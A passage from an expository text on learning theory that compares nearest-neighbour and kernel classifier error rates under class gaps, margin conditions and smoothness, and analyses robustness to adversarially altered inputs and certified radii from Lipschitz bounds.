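No learner can improve on the 1/n rate in the worst case. Suppose 121 points form an 11 by 11 grid in the unit square, spaced 0.1 apart, so that different classes are at least 0.1 apart however the points are labelled. Suppose also that 120 of the points have probability 1/n each, the last point has the remaining probability, and a fair coin toss decides each label. With probability about 120/(en), a new input falls on a point that is not in the training sample, and any learner can only guess its label. The expected error is therefore about 60/(en), a little over a quarter of the bound for the nearest-neighbour rule.

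This worst case requires many rare kinds of input. If all 225 cells are equally likely, the chance that a new input lands in a cell with no training examples is (1 − 1/225)^n. This falls exponentially with n and reaches 1% at about 1,030 examples instead of 8,300.

### Why smoothness alone gives a slower rate

Cesa-Bianchi assumes only that the class probability has Lipschitz constant L. He shows that the nearest-neighbour rule's expected error is at most L times the average distance from a new input to its nearest training example, plus twice the Bayes classifier's error. The factor of two arises because the neighbour's label and the new input's label are both random draws.

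He also divides the space into cells to bound the average distance. If the cell of x contains an example, the nearest one is no farther away than the cell's diameter. If the cell is empty, the nearest example could be as far away as the diameter of the whole space. Smaller cells reduce the first distance but leave more cells empty. With the best cell size, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of coordinates.

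With a gap, the cells don't need to shrink further once their diameter is below γ. The distance to a neighbour in the same cell then no longer matters, and more data only has to fill a fixed number of cells.

The difference is large even in two dimensions. On the unit square with deterministic labels, a gap of 0.1 between the classes implies L = 10. With 8,300 examples, Cesa-Bianchi's smoothness argument then limits the error to 95%, while the gap limits it to 1%. The smoothness argument needs about 7 billion examples to reach 1%.

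### The margin as an inverse Lipschitz constant

A learner usually doesn't know the gap, but can measure the sample gap, γ_S, which is the smallest distance between training examples with different labels. In a theory of classification based only on distances, a guarantee can depend on γ_S.

von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, wanted large-margin methods for objects that don't come as lists of numbers. Strings are one example, where a natural distance is the number of edits that turn one into the other. They label two classes +1 and −1 and look for a score function f that is at least 1 on every positive training example and at most −1 on every negative one. Among all such functions, they choose one with the smallest Lipschitz constant.

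The L in this theory belongs to the score function, so it is a property of the model. Its inverse is a margin in the sense of a distance. If s is a point on the decision boundary, where f(s) = 0, then for every training example x_i

1 ≤ |f(x_i) − f(s)| ≤ L · (distance from x_i to s),

so every training example is at least 1/L from the boundary.

The smallest possible L is 2/γ_S, because the scores of the two closest examples of different classes must differ by at least 2 over a distance of γ_S. (Murali and colleagues have 1/γ because their function only has to rise from 0 to 1.) One function that achieves this is

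f(x) = (distance to nearest negative example − distance to nearest positive example) / γ_S.

It is positive exactly when the nearest training example is positive, so it makes the same predictions as the nearest-neighbour rule. That rule is therefore a large-margin classifier, with a margin of 1/L, half the sample gap.

von Luxburg and Bousquet's own error bound is not very encouraging. It contains a term for how well Lipschitz functions can fit random labels, and for a fixed L this term shrinks only as n^(−1/d) in a cube with three or more dimensions. They suggest searching a smaller set of functions to avoid overfitting.

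### Error bounds that use the sample gap

In *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*, Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2018) obtain a faster rate by bounding the share of wrong predictions directly. They measure the size of a space by its doubling dimension, which is at most b if every ball can be covered by 2^b balls of half the radius. In Euclidean space the doubling dimension is proportional to the number of coordinates, but it is also defined for strings or images with a non-Euclidean distance.

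They bound the largest number of points, D, on which functions with Lipschitz constant L can produce every possible pattern of positive and negative scores, with every score at least 1/16 from zero. Two points whose scores have opposite signs must then be at least 1/(8L) apart. A bounded space has room for only so many points at that spacing, and Gottlieb and colleagues show that

D ≤ (16 · L · diameter)^dimension.

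If a function with this L scores all n training examples correctly, with scores at least 1 from zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on new inputs is at most

(2/n) · (D log₂(34en/D) log₂(578n) + log₂(4/δ)).

Apart from the logarithms, this bound falls as 1/n once n passes about (L × diameter)^dimension. The classical analysis, which uses only the smoothness of the class probability, gives a rate of n^(−1/(dimension+1)). The dimension now determines how many examples are needed before the faster rate begins, as the number of cells N does in the simpler argument.

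The formula assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, in a space of known diameter and dimension. It doesn't assume a gap between the true classes. Functions with a small L can produce only a limited variety of patterns, so if one of these functions fits many more than D random examples, the fit is unlikely to be luck. A wide gap between the classes in the sample shows that a function with a small L can fit the sample.

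Strictly, the formula applies to a value of L fixed in advance. To choose L after seeing the data, a learner can list candidate values beforehand, each twice the last, and divide δ among them. With a million examples, about 20 candidates are enough. Dividing δ increases the bound only slightly because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

The result concerns only the average error over new inputs. A guarantee for each input requires a gap between the classes in the population. The sample gap can't establish this, because it is never smaller than the population gap and can only shrink as more examples arrive.

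### Allowing for misfitted examples

A single mislabelled heartbeat can make the sample gap tiny. Gottlieb and colleagues therefore let the score function misfit k training examples, where a misfit is a wrong label or a score too close to zero. The bound becomes

k/n + √((2/n) · (D ln(34en/D) log₂(578n) + ln(4/δ))).

The first term is the fraction of training examples discarded. The second term uses the Lipschitz constant L of the remaining examples, but this term falls only as about 1/√n.

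Suppose five wrong labels among 10,000 examples reduce the sample gap from 0.1 to 0.01. Ignoring those five examples adds 0.0005 to the first term and makes L ten times smaller. In two dimensions, this makes the bound on D 100 times smaller.

For a given L, the learner can find the smallest set of examples to ignore by solving a matching problem. Two examples with different labels conflict if they are closer than 2/L, and the learner must ignore at least one example from each conflicting pair. With two classes, the smallest number it must ignore equals the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no example, which standard algorithms can compute. The learner repeats this for different values of L and keeps the value with the lowest total bound.

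If the classes overlap, this procedure still works but can't bring k/n to zero. For a fixed L, the number of conflicts grows with the sample, so the learner has to keep discarding a positive share of the examples.

### How large are the constants?

In the unit square with a sample gap of 0.1, L is 2/0.1 = 20 and the diameter is 1.41. Taking the dimension as 2 gives D ≤ (16 × 20 × 1.41)², or about 205,000. The plane's doubling dimension is actually about 2.8, which raises the bound to about 28 million.

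With D = 205,000, no misfitted examples and δ = 0.05, the bound stays above 100% until n reaches about 256 million, and it falls to 1% at about 44 billion. Counting cells gave 8,300 examples for an expected error of 1%. A fairer comparison requires an error of at most 1% with 95% probability. The error exceeds 20 times its average in at most one sample in 20, so 20 times as many examples, or 166,000, are enough.

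Most of the difference comes from general-purpose parts of the proof. The factor 16 inside D contributes a factor of 256 in two dimensions, and at 44 billion examples the two logarithms multiply to about 1,080. Counting cells also relies on a stronger assumption, that the true gap is 0.1. Gottlieb and colleagues' formula shows how the error depends on the gap and the dimension, but it is far too loose to certify a classifier trained on a data set of ordinary size.

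### When few inputs are near one half

Classes with no gap between them can still satisfy Audibert and Tsybakov's weaker condition, which requires that at most a fraction C · s^α of inputs have class probabilities within s of one half.

This helps because a classifier that picks the class with the higher estimated probability chooses wrongly at x only if its estimate is off by at least |p_1(x) − 1/2|. If the estimates are usually accurate to within ε, nearly all the wrong choices occur at inputs where p_1(x) is within ε of one half. Such inputs make up at most C · ε^α of all inputs, and a wrong choice at one of them raises the probability of error there by at most 2ε. The excess error is therefore roughly ε^(1+α) instead of ε.

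If the class probability is Lipschitz and inputs fill their region fairly evenly, ε shrinks as n^(−1/(d+2)) and the excess error as n^(−(1+α)/(d+2)). In the logistic example, where d = 1 and α = 1, halving the excess error takes 2.8 times as much data, instead of the 8 times it would take if α were 0.

Audibert and Tsybakov also proved that rates faster than 1/n are possible, contradicting a conjecture of the time. For Lipschitz class probabilities, the formula gives such a rate only if α is above d + 1. But if the class probability crosses one half inside a region that inputs fill evenly, α can't exceed 1, because all inputs within s/L of the crossing have class probabilities within s of one half, and the share of such inputs grows in proportion to s.

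A larger α is possible if inputs become sparse near the boundary, but then the estimates there have fewer neighbours and larger errors. Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, found the best possible rate without requiring inputs to be evenly spread. For Lipschitz class probabilities it is

n^(−(1+α)/(d+α+2)).

When α = 0, the condition rules nothing out, and this rate is n^(−1/(d+2)), the rate for estimating the class probability. As α grows, the rate approaches 1/n, the rate for classes with a gap. The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the excess error.

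| Condition | Rate | Data needed to halve the excess error, d = 2 | Data needed, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz only (α = 0) | n^(−1/(d+2)) | 16 times | 4,096 times |
| α = 1 | n^(−2/(d+3)) | 5.7 times | 91 times |
| α = 5 | n^(−6/(d+7)) | 2.8 times | 7.1 times |
| α = 20 | n^(−21/(d+22)) | 2.2 times | 2.9 times |
| Gap between classes | n^(−1) | 2 times | 2 times |

These rates leave out the constants. In the ten-dimensional cube with a gap of 0.1, the bound in the last row is vacuous until n is about 4 × 10^14.

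Zhang and colleagues also show that the structure of the class probability can matter more than the number of coordinates. If the class probability is a composition of Lipschitz functions, and each component either uses at most d* variables or takes a maximum, then d* replaces d in the rate. For example, a class probability that depends on 100 readings through functions of two variables has the same rate as one with two inputs. Neural networks attain this rate up to logarithmic factors if training finds the network with the lowest hinge loss (a standard penalty for low or wrong scores) among those of a suitable size.

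Labels can also be certain without a gap, as when two classes meet at a sharp boundary. *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions* (García and Petersen, 2025) studies this case. If the boundary is the graph of a Lipschitz function and the share of inputs within distance ε of it is at most proportional to ε^m, with m at least 1, then no learner's worst-case error can shrink faster than n^(−m/(m+d−1)). Earlier work had already shown that neural networks reach this rate up to logarithmic factors. Evenly spread inputs have m = 1, which gives n^(−1/d), so in ten dimensions halving the error takes about 1,000 times the data even though every label is certain. As m grows and inputs near the boundary become rarer, the rate again approaches 1/n.

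Exponential rates require a further assumption about rare inputs. In their 2026 paper on nearest neighbours, Yang and colleagues prove that the excess error of a vote among the k nearest neighbours falls as e^(−cn), for some constant c, if no class probability is within a fixed distance of one half. Their intermediate condition lets inputs approach one half but requires their share within t of it to fall as fast as exp(−b/t^β), for positive constants b and β. For Lipschitz class probabilities, the excess error then falls as

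exp(−c · n^(β/(β+d+2))).

With β = 4 and d = 2, for example, the exponent grows as √n.

This is consistent with the worst-case rate of 1/n because Yang and colleagues assume that every ball of radius r around a possible input has probability at least a constant times r^d, where d is the dimension of the region the data occupy. That assumption excludes the many rare kinds of input, each with probability of about 1/n, that produce the slower rate. In the heartbeat data, the constant would have to be small enough to cover the rarest beats, so the exponential fall would begin at a correspondingly larger n.

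## When do these assumptions guarantee robustness to altered inputs?

A known Lipschitz constant guarantees that the most probable class stays the same within a certain distance of an input. A known gap between classes guarantees that at least one classifier labels every possible input correctly, even after any alteration smaller than half the gap. Neither guarantee automatically applies to a classifier learned from a finite sample, and learning a robust classifier often takes more data than learning an accurate one.

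### How far from an input does the most probable class stay the same?

Suppose the two highest estimated class probabilities at x differ by g, and every estimate is within ε of the truth, where ε is the total of the bias and the sampling error. Let a be the class with the highest estimate and b any other class. The estimate for a may be too high by ε and the one for b too low by ε, so the true probabilities differ by at least g − 2ε. Moving from x to x′ lowers p_a by at most L‖x − x′‖ and raises p_b by at most the same amount. Therefore

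p_a(x′) − p_b(x′) ≥ g − 2ε − 2L‖x − x′‖.

The right-hand side is positive, and class a is still the most probable, as long as x′ is closer to x than

(g − 2ε) / (2L).

For their artificial data with overlapping classes, Murali and colleagues use L = 0.15, and an input with an effective sample count of 100 has ε = 0.26. If the two estimates are 0.9 and 0.1, then g = 0.8 and the radius is (0.8 − 0.52)/0.30, or about 0.93. With no estimation error the radius would be 2.67, so the uncertainty in the estimates reduces it by about two thirds.

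Even 2.67 is a conservative estimate for a logistic curve with L = 0.15, on which an input with a class probability of 0.9 lies 3.66 from the boundary. The formula gives a shorter distance because it allows for the maximum slope all the way to the boundary, but the logistic curve is that steep only at the boundary itself.

The radius is very sensitive to L. For the heartbeats, where the assumed L is 0.05, the same g and effective sample count give a radius of 2.65. All 100 readings could then change by 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1, without changing the most probable class. The radius is this large mainly because the assumed L is so small.

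### The most probable class may differ from the prediction

The radius of 0.93 applies to the true most probable class, which is the Bayes classifier's output. It doesn't apply to the learned classifier's output, which comes from a new vote among the training examples near the altered input.

Suppose the true class probability at x is 0.9 and an attacker moves the input by 0.5, well within the radius. With L = 0.15, the class probability there is still at least 0.825. But if only one training example lies within the bandwidth of 0.2, the vote returns that example's label, which is wrong up to about 20% of the time. If none does, the vote returns no answer.

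The radius also doesn't make the label certain, since the Bayes classifier can be stable around x and still be wrong there.

A system under attack usually receives only the altered input x′. The formula is still useful because distance is symmetric. If the estimates at x′ differ by g and are within ε of the truth, then every input within (g − 2ε)/(2L) of x′ has the same most probable class. This includes the original input if the alteration was small enough. However, the error bound ε must then hold at an input the attacker chose.

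### Why an attacker calls for a bound at all inputs at once

The bound of Murali and colleagues is pointwise, meaning that for any one input fixed in advance, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random training sample. If δ = 0.05, the bound may fail at up to 5% of inputs on average. That is acceptable for inputs that arrive at random, but an attacker who has seen the training data can search for points where the bound fails and move an input there.

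Suppose each dot in a region has a 70% chance of being red, and every vote uses five neighbours. The majority at any given place is blue about 16% of the time. If an attacker can move an input to any of 20 places that share no neighbours, the probability that at least one has a blue majority is 97%. The vote is therefore vulnerable even though the class probability is constant across the region, which means L = 0.

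Using more neighbours solves the problem. By Hoeffding's inequality, 75 neighbours at each place are enough for all 20 majorities to be red with probability at least 95%, and 162 at each are enough for 20,000 places. The number of neighbours only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of places an attacker can reach.

A uniform bound holds at all inputs at once. One way to get one is to lay a grid over the input space before seeing the data, divide the failure probability δ among the grid points, and use the confidence interval at the grid point nearest to each input. Extending that interval at both ends by L times the distance from the input to the grid point accounts for the most the function can change over that distance under the Lipschitz condition.

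For example, a grid of 10,000 points on a square with sides of 10 puts every input within 0.071 of a grid point. With L = 0.15, this distance adds 0.011 to the error bound. Dividing δ by 10,000 adds ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2 inside the square root of the sampling term. The table compares the two kinds of bound for g = 0.8, λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05.

| Effective sample count κ | ε at one fixed input | Radius | ε at all inputs | Radius |
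|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.42 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 1.93 | 0.17 | 1.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.058 | 2.28 | 0.082 | 2.12 |

With 100 neighbours, the uniform bound removes the radius entirely. With 10,000, it costs only 7% of it.

Inputs with many coordinates require many more neighbours. For lists of 100 readings between 0 and 1, a cubic grid that comes within 0.75 of every possible list has 7^100 points, so keeping the sampling term at 0.23 takes about 3,800 neighbours instead of 100.

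The grid gives a valid bound but not the narrowest one. *Asymptotic confidence bands for the histogram regression estimator* (2025) mentions no known large-sample confidence bands based on the Nadaraya–Watson estimator for Lipschitz functions of several inputs. A confidence band is a set of intervals that hold at all inputs together.

In terms of rates, a uniform guarantee costs little. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, study the largest error over all inputs when an attacker can alter each one. They assume numerical measurements with Gaussian noise and inputs that fill their region fairly evenly. For Lipschitz functions and alterations of up to ρ, the best possible error is of the order

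(ln n / n)^(1/(d+2)) + Lρ.

Without the logarithm, the first term is the usual rate for estimating a Lipschitz function at a single input. The second term comes from the attack and remains even if the function is known exactly. For someone who sees only x′, the best worst-case answer is the midpoint between the function's highest and lowest values within ρ of x′. That answer can still be off by half the difference between those values, and this error is at most Lρ.

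### Separated classes allow a perfectly robust classifier

Yang and colleagues prove that for r-separated data, where inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has astuteness 1 at radius r. Their classifier computes the distance from an input to the nearest possible input of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance.

To prove this, let x be a possible input of class y, and let x′ be an altered version at distance ρ < r from x. Class y is at most ρ away from x′, because x belongs to it. Every other class is at least 2r away from x, so by the triangle inequality it is at least 2r − ρ away from x′. Since ρ < r, 2r − ρ is greater than ρ, so y is the closest class to x′ and the classifier labels x′ correctly.

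In the separated line of dots, where r = 0.5, this classifier puts the boundary at t = 0, the middle of the gap. A blue dot at −0.5 can move any distance less than 0.5 without crossing the boundary.

At a radius of exactly r there can be a tie. If dots can occur at exactly −0.5 and 0.5, altering either one by 0.5 can move it to t = 0, where no label is right for both. Yang and colleagues' proof doesn't exclude such ties because it uses "at least" where it needs "more than". The theorem therefore holds in full for every radius below r, and also at r if the classes are more than 2r apart.

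In their proof, Yang and colleagues score each class by its distance from the input divided by r, and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, so an alteration of up to r changes it by at most 1. At a possible input, the correct class has a score of 0 and every other class has a score of at least 2, so the correct class still has the lowest score after any alteration smaller than r. The same argument works for any classifier whose scores change this slowly and differ by at least 2.

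The theorem is relevant to a debate about whether robustness must reduce accuracy. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution with overlapping classes for which any classifier with high accuracy has low astuteness. Yang and colleagues' theorem shows that this conflict does not exist when the classes are separated, at least for alterations smaller than half the gap.

### How close does a training example have to be?

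The classifier in the theorem uses every possible input of every class, which no learner has. The nearest-neighbour rule uses only the training examples, and it has a similar guarantee if one of them is close enough to the input.

Suppose a training example of the same class lies within a distance s of x. An alteration of size ρ moves the input to x′, which is at most s + ρ from that example. Training examples of other classes are at least γ from x and therefore at least γ − ρ from x′. The nearest training example to x′ has the right label if s + ρ is less than γ − ρ, so the prediction is correct for every alteration below

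(γ − s) / 2.

If γ = 1 and the distance s to the nearest example of the same class is 0.2, the radius is 0.4. As the sample grows and s shrinks towards zero, the radius approaches γ/2, which is the r in the theorem.

Unlike the radius from smoothness, this radius applies to the learned classifier's output. It also covers all alterations at once with no failure probability, so it holds whether or not the attacker has seen the training data.

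Someone who receives only x′ can use a related check. If the nearest training example is s′ away from x′, the original input was at most s′ + ρ from that example. If s′ + ρ is less than γ, the original input must have had the same label as the example, so the prediction is right for every alteration smaller than γ − s′.

We can also use the radius (γ − s)/2 to work out how much data the rule needs for robustness. To withstand alterations of size ρ, it needs a training example within γ − 2ρ of the input, instead of within γ. If we divide the space into N cells with diameters below γ − 2ρ, the earlier bound for empty cells, N/(en), also limits the expected loss of astuteness. The table gives the results for the unit square with γ = 0.1.

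| Alteration ρ | Required distance γ − 2ρ | Cells | Examples that guarantee 99% expected astuteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 225 | 8,300 |
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 841 | 31,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 5,041 | 185,000 |
| 0.049 | 0.002 | 501,264 | 18 million |

Robustness takes more data than accuracy alone, and the amount rises steeply as the size of the alteration, ρ, approaches its largest possible value, γ/2. In d dimensions, the number of cells, and with it the bound on the data needed, grows by a factor of about (γ/(γ − 2ρ))^d. For alterations half the largest possible size, this factor is about 4 in two dimensions and about 1,000 in ten.

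### Which learners reach full astuteness?

A learner can approach perfect accuracy on separated data without becoming robust to altered inputs. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives a simple example, a histogram classifier that repeatedly halves any cell containing many training examples and then takes a majority vote in each cell.

In their example, half the inputs are positive, spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, and half are negative, spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The gap is 0.25, so full astuteness is possible at a radius of 0.1. With enough data, the histogram makes a cell from 0.25 to 0.5. No training example falls in this cell, so it gets the default label, negative. An alteration of 0.1 can push any positive input above 0.15 into the cell. Such inputs make up a fifth of the total, so astuteness at radius 0.1 stays at 0.8 however large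 the sample grows, even though accuracy approaches 100%.

The histogram fails because ordinary accuracy depends only on the labels of possible inputs, while an attacker can move an input into the empty space between them. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that, in the limit of large samples, a weighted vote reaches full astuteness at every radius below r if it concentrates its weight on the nearest examples at altered inputs as well as original ones. More precisely, for any two distances a < b, each original input has a worst point within a of it, where examples more than b away get their largest share of the vote. That share, averaged over the original inputs, must approach zero as the sample grows.

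The nearest-neighbour rule meets this condition, and so does a vote among k neighbours if the ratio of k to the sample size tends to zero. Kernel rules meet it if the bandwidth shrinks to zero and the kernel decays faster than any inverse power of the distance, as a Gaussian does.

How fast the kernel falls matters because an altered input may be many bandwidths from every example. Suppose 10% of the inputs are at −1 and labelled blue, and 90% are at 1 and labelled red. With a kernel that falls as the inverse square of the distance, the classifier labels both points correctly once the bandwidth is small. But at a distance u from the blue point towards the red one, the blue examples have total weight proportional to 0.1/u² and the red ones 0.9/(2 − u)². The classifier therefore outputs red as soon as u exceeds 0.5, although the classes are far enough apart to permit robustness to any alteration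 below 1. With a Gaussian kernel, it outputs blue for every u below 1 once the bandwidth is small enough.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use the same two points to give an example of a classifier that is accurate but not robust, with a kernel whose weights stop falling at a distance of a fifth of the bandwidth. The example fails because this kernel gives distant examples 96% of the weight of the nearest ones, so the red majority outweighs the blue examples even at the unaltered blue point. With the inverse-square kernel, the classifier is accurate but not robust, as they intended.

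The finite-reach kernels of Murali and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they give distant examples no weight. In their experiment on separated data, the gap is 6.67 and the bandwidth is 0.2. An alteration of 1 can take an input beyond the reach of every training example, although the gap is wide enough for alterations of up to 3.3. A bandwidth of γ/2 would avoid this. Examples of other classes would then be out of reach for every ρ below γ/2, and the vote would be unanimous and correct for every ρ below γ/2 − s.

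In a test on two interlocking half-moons with no noise, the nearest-neighbour rule's astuteness at a radius of 0.1 approached 1 as the sample grew, while the histogram's fell to about 0.5. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri suggest that the histogram got worse because more data led to smaller cells, and so to more empty cells within an attacker's reach.

### Linear classifiers on separated data

The nearest-neighbour rule needs many examples in high dimensions because it allows boundaries of any shape. If a flat boundary separates the classes, a learner can use a linear classifier instead. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) study how many examples the learner then needs to achieve robustness.

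The guarantee depends on how far the attack radius is below the largest radius at which some linear classifier has astuteness 1. Suppose the two radii are equal. For any learner, there are distributions of this kind on which its expected loss of astuteness is at least of the order d/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of training examples. On the same distributions, the ordinary error of the standard maximum-margin method is at most of the order 1/n, regardless of d. For images with 784 pixels, robustness could therefore take hundreds of times as much data as accuracy.

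The difference arises because many flat boundaries separate the classes, and any of them is enough for accuracy, but only one keeps a distance of ρ from both classes. Robustness requires finding that one almost exactly, which takes examples near the edges of the classes, and the number needed grows with d.

If the boundary can keep a larger distance than ρ, the dependence on d disappears. Picture a ball of radius ρ around every possible input, and let m be the largest distance that a flat boundary can keep from all these balls. Bhattacharjee and colleagues train a perceptron, a simple linear classifier that corrects itself after each mistake, on the worst alteration of each example. Its expected loss of astuteness is at most of the order

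(diameter / m)² / n,

where the diameter is that of the whole set of balls.

For instance, suppose all inputs fit within a diameter of 1 and a flat boundary can stay 0.1 away from them. Leaving out constants, the bound on the ordinary error is 100/n. For alterations of up to 0.05, m is 0.05 and the diameter is at most 1.1, so the bound on the loss of astuteness is 484/n. For alterations of up to 0.09, it is about 13,900/n. As with nearest neighbours, the bound rises steeply as larger alterations leave less of the gap, but here it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. However, this result needs a much stronger assumption, because a gap between two classes doesn't imply that a flat boundary can separate them.

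### What robustness costs when classes overlap

If classes overlap, no classifier has astuteness 1, and the Bayes classifier may not be the most astute. Suppose the probability of the positive class oscillates around one half with period r/2. The Bayes classifier then switches labels so often that an alteration of size r can always change its answer, so its astuteness is 0. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time however the input is altered, so its astuteness is 0.5.

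The most astute classifier therefore cannot change its label everywhere the most probable class changes. Finding it amounts to choosing two sets of inputs more than 2r apart, one to label positive and the other negative, so that as many inputs as possible fall in the set that matches their true label.

Adversarial pruning, which Yang, Rashtchian, Wang and Chaudhuri proposed in 2019, approximates this from data. It removes the fewest training examples needed to leave different classes more than 2r apart, and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that pruning followed by nearest neighbours, or by a kernel rule whose kernel falls fast enough, approaches the best possible astuteness as the sample grows. On noisy half-moons, pruned nearest neighbours reached an astuteness of about 0.8 at a radius of 0.09, and a pruned histogram about 0.7.

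These results hold in the limit and don't show how high the best possible astuteness is. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, determine how much an attack must cost in the worst case. They compare a classifier's error under attack with the ordinary error of the Bayes classifier. For every classifier and every distribution, the difference lies between half of the following sum and the whole of it:

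(excess error without an attack) + (share of inputs whose prediction an attacker can change).

In the logistic example with k = 4 and alterations of up to 0.25, the Bayes classifier has no excess error, but an attacker can change its answer for 25% of inputs. The attack lowers its accuracy from 83% to 68%. This drop of 15 percentage points is within the result's bounds of 12.5 and 25.

A classifier can sometimes reduce this loss by ignoring small regions. Suppose a narrow blue stretch of width w lies within a red region, and blue's lead grows with distance from the edges at the rate L allows. Ignoring the stretch adds an excess error of order L · w², because the stretch is narrow and blue is only slightly more probable there. Keeping it makes all inputs within ρ of its edges vulnerable, a loss of order ρ. Ignoring it is therefore better if w is below about √(ρ/L). With L = 1 and ρ = 0.01,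 this width is about 0.1, ten times the size of the alteration.

In the worst case there are many such stretches. The only limit on their number is the margin condition of Audibert and Tsybakov, in which a larger α means fewer inputs near one half. For Lipschitz class probabilities and α up to 1, Zhang and colleagues show that the unavoidable cost is of the order

ρ^((1+α)/2).

With α = 1, the added error from altered inputs is proportional to ρ. With α close to zero, it is proportional to √ρ, so making the alterations 100 times smaller reduces it only tenfold. Even a learner who knows the class probabilities exactly has this added error. The analysis assumes that inputs fill their region fairly evenly, so it doesn't contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which requires an empty region between the classes.

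Accuracy and robustness can also conflict. For α below 1, over a range of attack sizes, no classifier can attain both the best rate for ordinary error and the best rate for error under attack. The conflict can be mild. In an example with d = 1, α = 1/2 and alterations of size 1/√n, requiring the best ordinary rate multiplies the excess error under attack by a factor of order n^(1/24), which is about 1.8 for a million examples, ignoring constants.

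Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that picks its bandwidths by measuring errors under attack on held-out data. They used 569 breast tumour cases with three features each, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Averaged over alteration sizes from 0 to 0.08, the method's error was 6.4%, compared with 8.9% for pruned nearest neighbours and 6.8% for a neural network trained on altered examples. Pruning's guarantee in the limit therefore doesn't make it the best choice for a small sample.

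### Letting the radius vary with the input

A single robustness radius can be too large for some inputs and too small for others. Suppose two kinds of heartbeat are 0.2 apart and a third is 5 away from both. A classifier that is robust at a radius of 1 must make errors on the first two kinds, but a radius of 0.1 is much smaller than the third kind allows.

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) proposes a target that adapts to the local separation. The ideal classifier gives the Bayes classifier's answer at every possible input, and elsewhere it copies the answer at the nearest possible input. It must keep its answer at x under any alteration that stays closer to x than to every input where x's class isn't the most probable. This includes all alterations smaller than half the distance from x to the nearest such input. In the heartbeat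 example, that means alterations of up to almost 0.1 for the first two kinds and almost 2.5 for the third.

The ideal classifier's astuteness over these regions equals the accuracy of the Bayes classifier. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that no other classifier can achieve the same astuteness over regions that are strictly larger around every input.

A vote among k nearest neighbours needs more neighbours to approach the ideal classifier than to approach the Bayes classifier's accuracy. For accuracy, k has to grow without limit while remaining a vanishing share of the sample. To approach the ideal classifier, k also has to grow faster than ln n. This is because, as with the 20 places an attacker could reach, the vote has to be right across a whole region at once, and a larger sample contains more separate groups of neighbours, any of which may have the wrong majority. Bhattacharjee and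 Chaudhuri show that slower growth fails even in the simple case where inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and p_1(x) = x.

They also tested two kernel rules on circles of different sizes, with 20% of the labels flipped at random. An exponential kernel, which falls fast enough with distance to satisfy their conditions, approached an astuteness of 0.8, the highest possible with that much noise. A kernel that falls more slowly, as a power of the distance, reached good accuracy, but its astuteness stayed lower, especially over larger regions.

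The varying radius avoids the conflict with accuracy by requiring robustness only to smaller changes where the classes meet. In the logistic example, an input at t = 0.01 must withstand only changes that keep it on the positive side of the boundary, so a change of 0.01 toward the boundary falls outside its region. The ideal classifier there is the Bayes classifier, which has an astuteness of 83% over the varying regions but only 68% at a fixed radius of 0.25.

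## What does a trained model's own Lipschitz constant prove?

An engineer can calculate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a trained model's scores, but not on that of the true class probabilities. This bound and the score margin at an input give a certified radius, a distance from the input within which the model's prediction can't change. The calculation needs no assumption about the data, but the prediction can still be wrong.

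### From a score margin to a certified radius

Let L now be the Lipschitz constant of each of a model's scores. As with the true class probabilities, moving from x to x′ shrinks the leading class's advantage by at most 2L‖x − x′‖. There is no estimation error to subtract, because the model's scores are known exactly. The prediction therefore stays the same for every x′ closer to x than

(score margin) / (2L).

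The radius is larger if the whole list of scores, treated as one vector, has Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance. Suppose the highest score falls by u and a rival score rises by v. Then u² + v² is at most (L‖x − x′‖)², and under that limit u + v is largest when u and v are equal, where it comes to √2 · L‖x − x′‖. The prediction therefore can't change within

(score margin) / (√2 L).

For example, suppose three classes have scores of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, so the score margin is 0.8. If each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is 0.4. If the whole vector has a constant of 1, which is a stronger condition, the radius is 0.57.

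Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for individual inputs. Their method bounds the steepest slope of the difference between two class scores within a ball of radius R around x, instead of using one constant for the whole input space. The prediction can't change within a distance of x equal to the score margin divided by that bound, or within R if R is smaller, because the bound doesn't apply outside the ball. The user picks the R that gives the largest guaranteed distance.

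A local bound can certify a much larger radius than a global one. Suppose a model for two classes on a line has a score difference that is −1 to the left of t = −0.05, is 1 to the right of t = 0.05, and rises linearly in between. The slope there is 20, so at t = 1 the global bound certifies a radius of only 1/20 = 0.05. The local bound certifies 0.95, since the scores are constant up to that distance. The true distance to the boundary is 1.

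Local bounds can still be loose. For one kernel classifier trained on MNIST digits, Hein and Andriushchenko's average certified radius was 0.058, while the smallest alteration their attack found averaged 1.91. The true average distance to the boundary lies between these two figures. Their method also needs a lot of computation for networks with many layers. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) introduced a calculation from Lipschitz constants and score margins that needs less computation and works for large networks. It also introduced a training procedure that enlarges the certified regions.

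### Neither L nor the score margin is informative alone

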